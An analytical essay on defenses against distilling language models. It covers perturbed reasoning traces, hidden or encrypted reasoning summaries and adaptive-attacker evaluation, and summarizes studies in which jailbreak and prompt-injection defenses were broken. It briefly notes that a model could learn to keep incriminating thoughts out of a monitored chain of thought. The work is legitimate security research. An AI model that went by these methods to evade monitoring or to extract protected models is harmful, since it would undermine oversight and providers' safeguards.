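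Zico Kolter, one of Savani's coauthors, acknowledged these limits in an April 2025 talk. He said the method "kind of" works and called it an initial exploration rather than something to deploy. One motive he gave for pursuing it is that companies have a commercial interest in preventing equally good open copies of their models. The other is safety. Kolter sees a benefit in keeping the most capable models closed for a period, so that people can understand what the models can do before anyone can clone them. Because this safety benefit requires only a delay, a defense could be worth having even if distillers eventually overcome it.

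### Moving the teacher away from the student

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, build the defense into the teacher by retraining its final layer, so it adds no work when the model responds to customers. Leaving out a temperature setting, the training minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \sum_t m_t \, \mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

The first term, the ordinary fine-tuning loss, keeps the teacher accurate. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the teacher's probabilities $q_t$ at position $t$ are from a proxy student's probabilities $p_t$. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the two apart. It does this only in the reasoning, because the mask $m_t$ is 1 there and 0 in the final answer.

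The teacher was the same 7-billion-parameter model that Savani and colleagues used. Training it for 100 steps on GSM8K raised its accuracy on that test by 1.5 points and lowered its accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, by 2.4 points. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma student's scores fell by 22.7 points on GSM8K and by 39.0 on a commonsense test not used in the defensive training. A Llama student of the same size lost between 9.0 and 20.8 points across four tests. Using two proxies instead of one changed the results by less than a point.

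How much of the students' gain the defense blocked is unclear, because Li and colleagues describe the comparison student in one place as distilled from the undefended teacher and in another as the original pretrained model. If it was the original model, distillation left the students worse than before, but if it was a distilled student, part of the gain may have survived. The strength setting also leaves little room for error. The default was $3 \times 10^{-5}$, and at $10^{-4}$ both the teacher and the student scored near zero.

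DOGe rests on a weaker principle than ADS. ADS estimates whether a token would harm the student, while DOGe only makes the teacher's reasoning unlike what a student would write. Unfamiliar text can be very good training data, since a student has little to learn from text it could have written itself. The retrained teacher tended to add expressions of doubt and redundant checks, and occasionally meaningless reasoning. These additions are probably what harmed the student, but the loss function doesn't rule out other unfamiliar text that would help it.

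A provider that returns token probabilities has more to protect than text. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, designed a defense for this case only. They want to reduce the conditional mutual information

$$I(X; Z \mid Y) = H(X \mid Y) - H(X \mid Z, Y)$$

where $X$ is the text so far, $Y$ is the correct next token, $Z$ is the teacher's list of raw scores (its logits), and $H$ measures uncertainty. The quantity says how much the scores reveal about the text beyond what the correct token already reveals. This is the same extra information that helped Hinton's student recognize a digit it had never seen.

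Their method multiplies the logits by a learned matrix before the provider releases them. They train the matrix to keep the correct token's score high while turning the gradient that a proxy student would receive away from its original direction. By the end of training, the original and altered gradients were about 101 degrees apart, so the altered logits pushed the proxy slightly against the original direction.

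On MATH500, the teacher's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 50.4%. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 49.4% after training on correct solutions alone, 50.8% when it also learned from the teacher's original logits, and 44.0% with the altered logits. A rival would therefore do better to ignore the altered logits and train on the solutions alone, which would leave its student only 1.4 points below one trained with the original logits.

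The theory supports the method less than it seems to. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying the logits by a matrix can't increase the conditional mutual information. But an invertible matrix doesn't reduce it either, because the original logits can be recovered, and nearly all matrices of the kind they train are invertible. The harm to students more likely comes from the misdirected gradients. Fang and colleagues also point out that the information is lowest when the logits show only the correct token, which leaves the student only labels to train on. A provider can get close to this by not returning probabilities, so the defense is mainly of interest to providers whose customers need probabilities.

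### Rewriting the reasoning after the teacher has finished

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) explains most clearly why people and models might need different things from a trace. Its method, PART, makes two changes to a finished trace, each based on one such difference.

The first change removes what Ding and colleagues call self-talk, such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let's see". These words tell a reader almost nothing, but they have a large effect on training. At any position, the squared length of the gradient with respect to the student's logits is

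$$\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y$$

where $p_i$ is the student's probability for token $i$ and $p_y$ is its probability for the token that the teacher wrote. The expression is close to 0 when the student already expected that token, and at least about 1 when it thought the token very unlikely. Students give low probabilities to self-talk, even late in training, so these words account for a large share of what changes in the model. They may also teach something, because "Wait" often comes just before a model checks its work.

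The second change moves conclusions ahead of the reasoning that supports them. People are used to reading a lemma before its proof. A language model can do only limited computation per token, so it often needs to write out the steps before it can reach a conclusion, and a student model that learns to state its conclusions first has to guess them.

Ding and colleagues trained students of several sizes on about 17,000 traces, either original or rewritten by GPT-4o. The average in the table covers AIME 2024, MATH-500, a coding test and GPQA Diamond.

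| Student | AIME, original traces | AIME, rewritten traces | Average, original | Average, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0% | 8.8% | 32.4% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.7% | 22.1% | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.8% | 25.8% | 60.8% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 54.2% | 46.9% | 69.8% | 63.7% |

The rewriting leaves the final answers unchanged, so the teacher loses no accuracy. In a small study with 31 questionnaires, most participants found the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals. Ding and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do the rewriting, which added about 4% to the computation.

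The damage is consistent but far from complete. Ding and colleagues describe the largest student's drop on AIME as a 13.5% degradation, which doesn't account for the student's score before distillation. Muennighoff and colleagues measured 26.7% for a closely related 32-billion-parameter model before distillation. Using that as a rough baseline, PART blocked about 27% of the student's gain from distillation.

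Buying more text may not be an easy way around PART. The 7-billion-parameter Math student averaged 43.6% after training on about 114,000 rewritten traces from a second dataset, compared with 49.9% after training on 17,000 original traces from the first. The comparison is loose because the datasets differ, but Ding and colleagues also found that a small number of original traces beat a much larger number of rewritten ones within the second dataset. If this holds elsewhere, PART could make distillation considerably more expensive without preventing it.

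Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. They use a second language model to rewrite each trace to make it less useful for training while keeping its meaning and correct answer. In the best version, another model proposes instructions for the rewriter. The researchers then train proxy students on the rewritten traces, score each instruction by how much accuracy those students lose, and use the scores to get better proposals. This measures how whole traces affect a trained student, whereas ADS estimates how one token affects one small training step.

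Students trained on these traces scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, and accuracy fell by up to 61.3%. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH. Ma and colleagues explain that the rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. It could do this because it had about 120 billion parameters and the teacher had 7 billion. A company defending its best model has no stronger model to do the rewriting, so it shouldn't expect the same improvement. It would also have to pay to rewrite every trace.

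Ma and colleagues also developed methods that use gradients to alter the traces directly, but these harmed students less than the written instructions did. This is somewhat surprising, since the gradient methods explicitly target the student's loss. It suggests that a capable language model already encodes a good deal about what makes reasoning hard to learn from. In a comparison with ADS and DOGe, Ma and colleagues' best method harmed students more and left the teacher considerably more accurate.

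The studies disagree about whether stronger students are easier to harm. Ma and colleagues found that more capable students lost more, and suggest that such students learn the corrupted patterns more effectively. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, the average score fell by 11.0 points for the 14-billion-parameter student but only 6.1 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Larger students matter most to a provider because a serious rival would start from the best model it could get. Apart from Ding and colleagues' two largest, the students covered here had at most 7 billion parameters.

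Most of these first results also come from passive students, which train on the traces as given. Ma and colleagues are a partial exception because they also tried paraphrasing the traces and giving more weight to the informative steps. A company spending heavily on distillation would probably inspect its data before training on it, and Kolter expected that filtering the text afterwards could get around ADS.

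## The case for hiding or summarizing the model's reasoning

Antidistillation sampling, DOGe and PART all give the customer altered text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly rely on a simpler defense. They withhold the reasoning trace and give the customer the model's unaltered answer, usually with a short summary of the reasoning.

The case for hiding or summarizing a model's reasoning is that most customers need only the final answer, while a rival training its own model would learn more from the reasoning. If a customer asks for a program, for example, the rival would rather have the thousands of words of planning, failed attempts and corrections that led to it than the program itself. If this is right, a provider can make its outputs much less useful for training by cutting text that most customers would never read.

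Withholding the trace also avoids several problems with the other defenses. The model still reasons in full before it answers, so its accuracy doesn't fall. The provider doesn't need a proxy student, so it doesn't have to guess what the rival's student is like. And a rival can't recover by filtering what the provider never sent, although it can try to reconstruct the reasoning from a summary.

The weaker half of the argument is that customers don't need the reasoning trace. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026) objects that customers pay for the reasoning and that it often contains the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

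### Why traces teach more than answers

Call the question $x$, the trace $r$ and the answer $y$. A student trained on both the trace and the answer minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x, r)$$

Each term is a sum over tokens, like the text loss $L_{\text{text}}$. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so $y$ has at most three digits, while $r$ can run to thousands of tokens. Nearly all the training signal is therefore in the first term. At each token of the trace, the student has the fairly small task of predicting the next step from everything written so far, and together these steps make up a method.

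Without the trace, the student can train only on $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_r p_\theta(r \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, r)$$

The sum runs over every trace the student might write, which is too many to compute. The rival could train the student to state the answer immediately, but on a hard problem this mostly teaches it to guess. The rival could also have the student write many traces and reinforce the ones that reach $y$. This is RL with the teacher's answers as the answer key. It can work well, but the rival has to use its own compute to repeat a search that the teacher has already done, and the student learns nothing from problems it never solves.

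A summary reveals more than the answer alone but less than the full reasoning. It may show which approach worked while leaving out most of the steps, so the student has to make larger jumps between the ones that remain. Shorter reasoning sometimes suits small student models better, though, so the missing steps aren't always a disadvantage.

Distillers' attempts to collect reasoning traces are some evidence that they value them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls traces a prime target. Of the three campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026, DeepSeek's targeted reasoning, and Moonshot's tried in a later phase to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces.

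The largest of the three campaigns, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, fits the argument less well because it targeted coding by agents and the use of software tools. The developer's own software often has to carry out a model's tool calls, so the provider can't hide them. A rival can therefore record much of what an agent did, even if the provider withholds the trace that shows why.

### How hidden reasoning became normal

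OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Users saw only a summary of its reasoning. Developers paid for every reasoning token but didn't get even the summary, according to Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*.

Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes and discusses several reasons OpenAI gave for hiding o1's reasoning. OpenAI wanted to keep the option of monitoring the chain of thought, and it didn't want to show customers an "unaligned" one. It also mentioned user experience and "competitive advantage". Willison takes the latter to mean stopping other companies from training on the reasoning.

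The first two reasons are connected. A trace is useful for monitoring only if the model hasn't learned to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. If customers could read the trace, OpenAI would have a reason to train the model to make it presentable, and that training could teach the model to hide such thoughts. Without that training, the trace may contain unsafe material, which is a reason not to show it to customers. Asimov Addendum treats this problem and competition as OpenAI's two main incentives for hiding the trace.

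These incentives call for different kinds of summary. A long, faithful account of the model's steps, with any dangerous material removed, would satisfy the concern about monitoring, but it would also be excellent training data. Only the concern about competitors gives a provider a reason to make the summary less informative than this.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, whose users could read all of its reasoning. Its weights were also public, so anyone with enough computing power could generate as many traces as they liked. The February article *openai now reveals more of its o3 mini models thought process* (2025) reports that many AI researchers preferred this approach because it made the model easier to study and sometimes let users see that it was on the wrong track, whereas OpenAI's summaries had at times been wrong. That month, OpenAI began to show more of the reasoning of o3-mini,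 a newer model, but still not the raw text.

Other models besides R1 had readable traces at the time. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking showed its reasoning, which let Muennighoff and colleagues collect the traces for s1. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, also showed its reasoning in full.

In May 2025, Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries, and Anthropic introduced summaries with its Claude 4 models, using a smaller model to condense the longer traces. After that, nobody could build a dataset from the newest Gemini models the way s1's was built.

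In late 2026, all three companies still show customers summaries, while developers of open-weight models generally leave the traces visible. *What Is Reasoning*, a developer's essay, welcomes this openness but adds that the traces can be long and confusing, which is probably a good reason to separate them from what users normally see.

Companies' stated reasons for hiding reasoning have changed more than the practice has. In 2024, OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, now calls the traces "protected reasoning" and warns that extracting them can help others reproduce the model's capabilities. Both OpenAI and Anthropic emphasize that a copy may have those capabilities without the original's safeguards. This concern is reasonable, but hiding the reasoning also serves the companies' commercial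 interest, so the policy alone is little evidence of which matters more to them.

The open models also limit what hiding can achieve. A rival can train on R1's traces for free, just as DeepSeek trained its own distilled students on them. Hiding a closed model's traces therefore protects only what a rival couldn't learn from the free ones, which may be very little unless the closed model is well ahead on a task.

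### Reasoning that customers carry but cannot read

Hiding the trace creates a practical problem for the provider, because the model may need it again. With a typical API, the developer's software sends the whole conversation with every request, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of available tools and all earlier messages. A model partway through a long programming task also benefits from its earlier reasoning, since it may otherwise have to work out the same things again. The provider therefore needs a way to return the reasoning to the model without showing it to the customer.

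A provider can store the hidden reasoning on its own servers. Goedecke, a software engineer, sees OpenAI's Responses API as a workaround for the company's decision to conceal reasoning, and he criticizes OpenAI for promoting it as a faster and simpler interface. He thinks the company should have admitted that its reasoning models perform poorly through the older interface, which wasn't designed for a provider that hides information from the user.

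Another option is to encrypt the reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a support page for developers, explains that the API returns Claude's reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block". The developer's software can't read the block but stores it and sends it back with the next request. Anthropic can then decrypt it for the model.

Like the digital signatures discussed earlier, an encrypted block of reasoning is useful to the customer, but a practical student model can learn nothing from it. The block is useful only while the customer stays with the provider, because nobody else can decrypt it. The encryption also doesn't protect the text Claude writes after reading the decrypted reasoning. The customer can see that text, so the reasoning stays secret only if Claude doesn't repeat it.

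In 2026 researchers recovered hidden reasoning through providers' own interfaces, which the providers then tightened. Anthropic's main change, preserved thinking, took effect for new accounts on August 31. It ties each block of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 describes the mechanism in its report on the launch of Claude Fable 5.1, *Claude最强Fable 5.1发布！8项屠榜，最高降价45%，反蒸馏机制上线* (2026). Each block has a signature, which the API uses to check whether the current model may read the block and whether everything before it in the conversation is unchanged. A developer who has edited the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message gets an error. The developer can instead have the API remove the affected blocks, and the model then answers without them.

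On some models, Anthropic also ties each block to the account that created it or to linked accounts, such as others in the same organization. If any other account sends the block, the API drops it and continues without an error. The table shows where each rule applies. New accounts are those created on or after August 31, 2026.

| Model | Tied to the conversation, new accounts | Tied to the conversation, older accounts | Tied to the account |
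|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |

The rules also cover customers who use these models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Users of Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, don't need to do anything, because the products handle the blocks.

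Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. It acknowledges that developers have legitimate reasons to edit a conversation, such as shortening a long one, and some of them had to change their software. It let older accounts keep editing conversations on four models, but not on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which suggests how it weighed the disruption to developers.

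Anthropic ties reasoning blocks to accounts so that outsiders can't use a shared or leaked transcript to expose private information in the reasoning, and so that a distiller whose account is banned can't easily move the collected blocks to a new one. It also restricts moving reasoning from its more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards.

OpenAI made similar changes with GPT-6.2, released in November 2026. According to the news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に*, 2026), OpenAI ties reasoning to the conversation it came from and discards any reasoning that follows an edited message. It also prevents older, less protected models from reading the reasoning of newer ones.

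### How much the summaries hold back

These measures keep the trace secret, but that is worth the trouble only if a student model learns much less from a summary than from the full trace. Both companies have published experiments on this.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that its new methods had cut the data distillers collected by roughly 90 to 99 percent. The experiment instead measured how much the reasoning helps a distiller who gets it. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, a student model trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summarized traces scored 71.8%. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model has to change each project's code so that it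 passes a set of tests.

The 8.6-point difference is 43 problems out of 500. If only the choice of test problems mattered, its standard error would be about 2.7 points, so that choice is unlikely to explain the difference. Scores can also vary when the same student is trained twice, and we can't estimate by how much from one pair of results.

Reports of the experiment don't name the student model or give the amount of training data. They also omit the student's score before training, which is needed to compute the share of the gain that summarizing blocked. If the student started at 40%, the full traces would have raised its score by 40.4 points, and summarizing would have blocked 8.6 of those points, or 21%. If it started at 70%, summarizing would have blocked 83% of the gain. Both starting scores are hypothetical, but each is plausible for some open model. They lead to opposite conclusions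 about the defense, because a rival training on the summaries would still get most of the gain in the first case but little of it in the second.

A student model that solves 71.8% of these problems is good at programming, whatever its starting score. The result supports hiding the trace to reduce what a rival gains, but it doesn't show that summaries are safe to release.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an experiment on abilities that could be dangerous. An Astra-class teacher, one of OpenAI's most capable models, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Two copies of the same student model then trained on its work, one with the summaries that users see and the other with the full traces. Both then went through a light round of RL. 日本時事新聞 gives their scores on two cybersecurity tests with the largest reasoning allowance,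 about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as web browsers.

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before RL | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After RL | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before RL | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After RL | 30.6% | 38.4% |

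The student with full traces did better in every row. The teacher's tasks were defensive, yet its reasoning helped a student attack software. OpenAI concludes that large numbers of full traces, even from permitted work, can teach skills that go beyond the original tasks. This strengthens the case for hiding traces, because a provider that only refused dangerous requests would still release the reasoning from harmless ones.

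The order reversed when the students had fewer tokens to reason with. After RL, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%. A likely explanation is that the second student had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. Summaries might therefore be better training data for a rival that wants a cheap, fast model. The scores in the table would matter more to a rival trying to match the teacher on its hardest tasks, or to a government worried about cyberattacks.

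RL made a larger difference than the traces did on SEC-bench Pro. Before RL, the student trained on full traces scored 11.8 points higher than the student trained on summaries. RL then raised the summary-trained student by 29.1 points, well past the other student's score before RL. RL also improved the student trained on full traces, which kept a lead of 7.8 points. On ExploitBench, its lead grew from 6.4 points to 9.8. A company that can afford RL still loses something without the traces, but more RL may make up part of the loss. These results come from one light round of RL, so they don't show how much that would cost.

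OpenAI plans to repeat the test with other students and training methods. This would help, since both experiments come from companies with a commercial interest in the result. Training a student on the same answers without any reasoning would also be informative. If it did about as well as the student trained on summaries, the summaries would be adding little to what a student can learn from the answers. If it did much worse, a provider could protect its model further by shortening the summaries.

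## Why defenses must be tested against attackers who adapt

Most results for altered outputs come from tests on passive students, but a rival that saw its student getting worse would try something else. Much of the disagreement about output-level defenses is therefore about which attackers a defense must withstand.

Security researchers answer that question with a threat model, a statement of what attackers can see and do and what resources they have. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is complete, by someone who knows how the defense works and is limited only by the threat model. In distillation, the equivalent is an adaptive student, a model whose trainer counters the defense by changing how they collect the teacher's outputs or how they train on them.

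Testing a defense against a fixed attacker proves little because the defense may work only if the attacker doesn't react. Suppose a provider adds the same misleading sentence to every response, and a student model trained on the unedited responses scores 20 points lower. A trainer who reads a few responses, notices the sentence and deletes it avoids the loss, so the test measures the defense only against trainers who never look at their data.

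Athalye and colleagues also recommend scoring a defense on the best of several attacks for each image, not on the one attack that does best overall. If two attacks each fool a classifier on a different half of the images, either one alone leaves its accuracy at 50%, but together they reduce it to zero. The equivalent score for a distiller is

$$S^* = \max_{a \in A} S(a)$$

where $A$ is the set of strategies the trainer can try and $S(a)$ is the score of the student that strategy $a$ produces. A defense that holds students to 40%, 42% and 55% under three strategies has held the rival to 55%, because the rival will test all three students and keep the best.

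### Four rounds of broken defenses

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a classifier mislabels it. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses against such images from one 2018 conference. The designers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but offered no proofs. Attackers usually find a harmful alteration by following the classifier's gradient, and seven of the defenses worked by making that gradient useless. The harmful alterations still existed, and the researchers found them in other ways, breaking six of the seven defenses completely and one partly. One defense's designers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but that attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

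The researchers could not make the other two defenses perform worse than claimed. Both trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the better one still classified 47% of altered images correctly. It generated new attacks against the current classifier throughout training, so the defense had already faced attacks that adapted as the classifier changed.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defenses that their designers had tested adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The researchers then chose 13 recent defenses, almost all with adaptive tests, and got past every one. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without changing it to suit their own. The successful attacks were also simpler than the ones in the original papers. An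 adaptive test is therefore little evidence that a defense works if the test was weak.

Tools that protect artists are a closer parallel to antidistillation, because they too try to make data bad for training without spoiling it for people. Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth add faint changes to a picture so that an image model trained on it can't copy the artist's style. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) cleaned protected work by ten artists with ordinary image-processing tools, then trained image models on it. They asked people to compare the models' imitations with those from models trained on unprotected work. If the protection had no effect, people would prefer the imitation from protected work 50% of the time, and if it were very strong, almost never. With the most effective cleaning method, the median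 rate was above 40% for all three protection tools.

Glaze did poorly even when nobody tried to get around it. People preferred the imitation from protected work 30% of the time, whereas the designers' own evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues had used a standard training script, which they hadn't chosen to defeat Glaze, but it differed from the designers' in its software library, model and settings. Neither artists nor companies selling API access can control which training setup an imitator uses.

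Glaze's designers responded with a new version that counters the specific methods in the study. It can't protect pictures that people have already downloaded, because those copies have only the protection they had when the artist posted them.

The most recent round concerned language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its developer forbids, and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Against one defense, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. In a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants in a competition collectively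 succeeded in every case. An evaluation that uses only automated attacks can therefore miss many attacks that would work.

The four studies are less independent than they look, because Nicholas Carlini is an author of all four and Florian Tramèr of three. Both are exceptionally good at breaking defenses, and a typical rival might be less skilled. But Hönig and colleagues needed only tools that anyone could download. The selection of defenses seems fair. Athalye and colleagues examined every defense at the conference that fitted their criteria, and Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defense they had picked.

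### Defenses against model copying have failed too

*Undistillable* proposed the best-known early defense against distillation. *Undistillable* (2021) describes a "nasty teacher", an image classifier that gives the right answer but attaches misleading probabilities to the wrong ones. Its training minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} - \omega \tau^2 \, \mathrm{KL}(n, t)$$

This loss is almost the same as DOGe's, with a normal teacher $t$ in place of the proxy student. $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss for getting the labels right, $n$ stands for the nasty teacher's outputs, $\tau$ is a temperature, and $\omega$ sets the strength.

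Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) found two ways around it in *Distilling the Undistillable*. The first flattened the teacher's probabilities so that the false peaks mattered less. The second combined the nasty teacher with further models, each trained to disagree with the one before it, so that their false peaks partly canceled. The table shows some results for the second method, with all scores as percentages. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of small images, and the students are small standard networks.

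| Student and test | No teacher | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher, passive student | Nasty teacher, adaptive student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 68.90 | 72.75 | 3.15 | 71.06 |
| ShuffleNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 71.43 | 74.43 | 63.67 | 75.23 |
| MobileNetV2, TinyImageNet | 55.69 | 61.00 | 0.85 | 61.01 |

In the first row, the defense blocked 44% of what the adaptive student could have gained from the teacher. The rival already had labeled images and could reach 68.90% without the teacher. The normal teacher added 3.85 points to that, and the adaptive student, at 71.06%, still got 2.16 of them, or 56%. The passive student's collapse to 3.15% makes the defense look nearly perfect, but the rival would never have kept a student that bad. The recovery from 3.15% to 71.06% also exaggerates the defense's failure, since most of it only brings the student back to what the rival could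 reach alone.

In the other two rows, the adaptive student recovered the whole gain or more. Jandial and colleagues searched for good training settings for their adaptive students but used fixed settings for the students of the normal teacher, which probably makes the attack look slightly stronger than it is. Their methods also need a score for every class, which a text-only API doesn't return. They also proposed a stronger nasty teacher, but their reported results for it come from ordinary distillation, the kind of test that had made the first nasty teacher look safe.

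*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It adjusts open models such as Qwen3-8B to be "undistillable" by a smaller model of the same family. The adjusted Qwen teacher scores about as well as the original on two mathematics tests but misleads its students. The nasty teacher had also passed a test of whether it could stay accurate while misleading students.

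Other defenses altered the predictions that a classifier returned to its customers. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) noted that this weakened some copying attacks but not all, because an attacker could still copy a simple network from its top prediction alone. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *D-DAE*, introduced "defense-penetrating" extraction. *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) describes a framework of this kind that infers from the pattern of outputs which defense the provider is using, and estimates the original outputs. Against four defenses, the framework improved the copies' accuracy by up to 82.42%, though the typical gain may have been much smaller.

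Designers can also plan for adaptive attackers from the start. In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) report that their defense does significantly better against adaptive attacks than earlier defenses, with less harm to the predictions that customers get. They agree that earlier methods of altering predictions couldn't withstand the latest attacks. The evidence so far doesn't show that every such defense is worthless, but good results against passive copying are little reason to trust one.

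### Specifying the distiller

No useful defense could pass a test in which "adaptive" meant unlimited, so Libon and colleagues propose describing each attacker by three things, written $(Q, D, P)$.

The query budget $Q$ is the number of times the attacker can call the teacher. The data budget $D$ is the number of different prompts it has. An attacker with 10,000 mathematics problems and 30,000 calls could ask each problem three times, or ask each once and use the other 20,000 calls on problems the teacher got wrong. With only 5,000 calls, it would have to choose which half of the problems to ask. Writing a good new prompt takes much more effort than sending an old one again, but researchers usually treat $Q$ and $D$ as one number, the size of the dataset.

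The interface profile $P$ describes what the API accepts, what the provider does to the response, and what the API returns. It includes whether customers can set the temperature, whether the provider summarizes the reasoning, and whether the API returns token probabilities. Some APIs also let customers write the first words of the response, which the model then continues. DeepSeek offers this, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so the same defense could protect one company's model and fail on the other's. When Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, changing only whether customers could write those first words changed their conclusion about the defense.

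This framework places no limit on what the attacker does on its own computers, including cleaning the text, discarding bad examples and training the student. The provider can limit calls to its API, but it cannot control what happens to the text afterwards.

Libon and colleagues suggest setting $Q$ with a "matched-utility budget", which gives the distiller as many attempts per prompt as an honest user would need to get a correct answer. If a defended teacher is right 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, an honest user needs $1/0.8 = 1.25$ attempts on average, so a distiller with 10,000 prompts gets 12,500 calls. If the defense cuts the teacher's accuracy to 50%, the distiller gets 20,000. A defense that harms honest users more therefore has to withstand a stronger attacker, which discourages designers from protecting a model by making its answers worse. The budget assumes that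 people can recognize a wrong answer, which is easy for a problem with an answer key but hard for a legal memo, where an honest user may not know to ask again.

Existing evaluations cover very little of this space. According to Libon and colleagues, the attacker sent each prompt once, collected only text and trained on it without filtering in Jiang's *DistillGuard* and in the tests of antidistillation sampling, DOGe, PART, Ma and colleagues' trace rewriting and *Hiding in Plain Sight*. Fang and colleagues' test differed only in giving the attacker token probabilities as well. Apart from Ma and colleagues' extra tests with paraphrased traces, these seven evaluations made nearly the same assumptions about the attacker, although they used different teachers, students and benchmarks.

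Such tests can still show that a defense fails. Jiang used only a passive student, reasoning that a defense it can beat would also lose to a more capable attacker. Nine defenses were each tested on three benchmarks, and only one of the 27 combinations substantially reduced what the student learned. The other 26 results are therefore evidence against the defenses as Jiang built them. The one good result, for removing the reasoning from mathematics answers, gives only an upper limit on the protection.

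### What a sound evaluation reports

The failures above suggest what to ask of anyone who claims that a defense works.

- Retries: how the student does at several values of $Q$, including the number of attempts that an honest user would need.
- Free clean-up: how well the best student does after its trainer has filtered, repaired or reweighted the text. The evaluation should also list the attacks that failed. Tramèr and colleagues complain that papers usually describe only the final, successful attack, which makes it hard for others to learn how to find one.
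- Other student families: results for students that differ from the proxy in developer, size and training recipe. Glaze shows how much a change of script can matter, and Jiang's teacher and student both came from the Qwen family.
- Generation cost: the extra computation and delay for each response, since the provider has to bear them on every honest request as well.
- Quality of the text: whether a reader can still follow the reasoning.
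- Later training: the student's score after reinforcement learning, because a serious rival wouldn't stop at distillation.

The nasty teacher is a reason to report one more number, the score that the rival could reach by training without the teacher.

### How far the comparison holds

Some differences between these fields favor a company defending its model. In the work on adversarial images, the attacker knew the model's weights and every detail of the defense. A distiller doesn't know how strongly the provider altered the outputs or which proxy student it used. A distiller also gets slower feedback, because it has to train a student and test it, while someone trying to jailbreak a model sees at once whether a prompt worked.

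However, keeping a defense secret may not help much. Hönig and colleagues bypassed Glaze without access to its code. Against one defense that relied on a hidden prompt, Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge. A distiller can also experiment for as long as it likes on text it has already collected, without the provider seeing those experiments.

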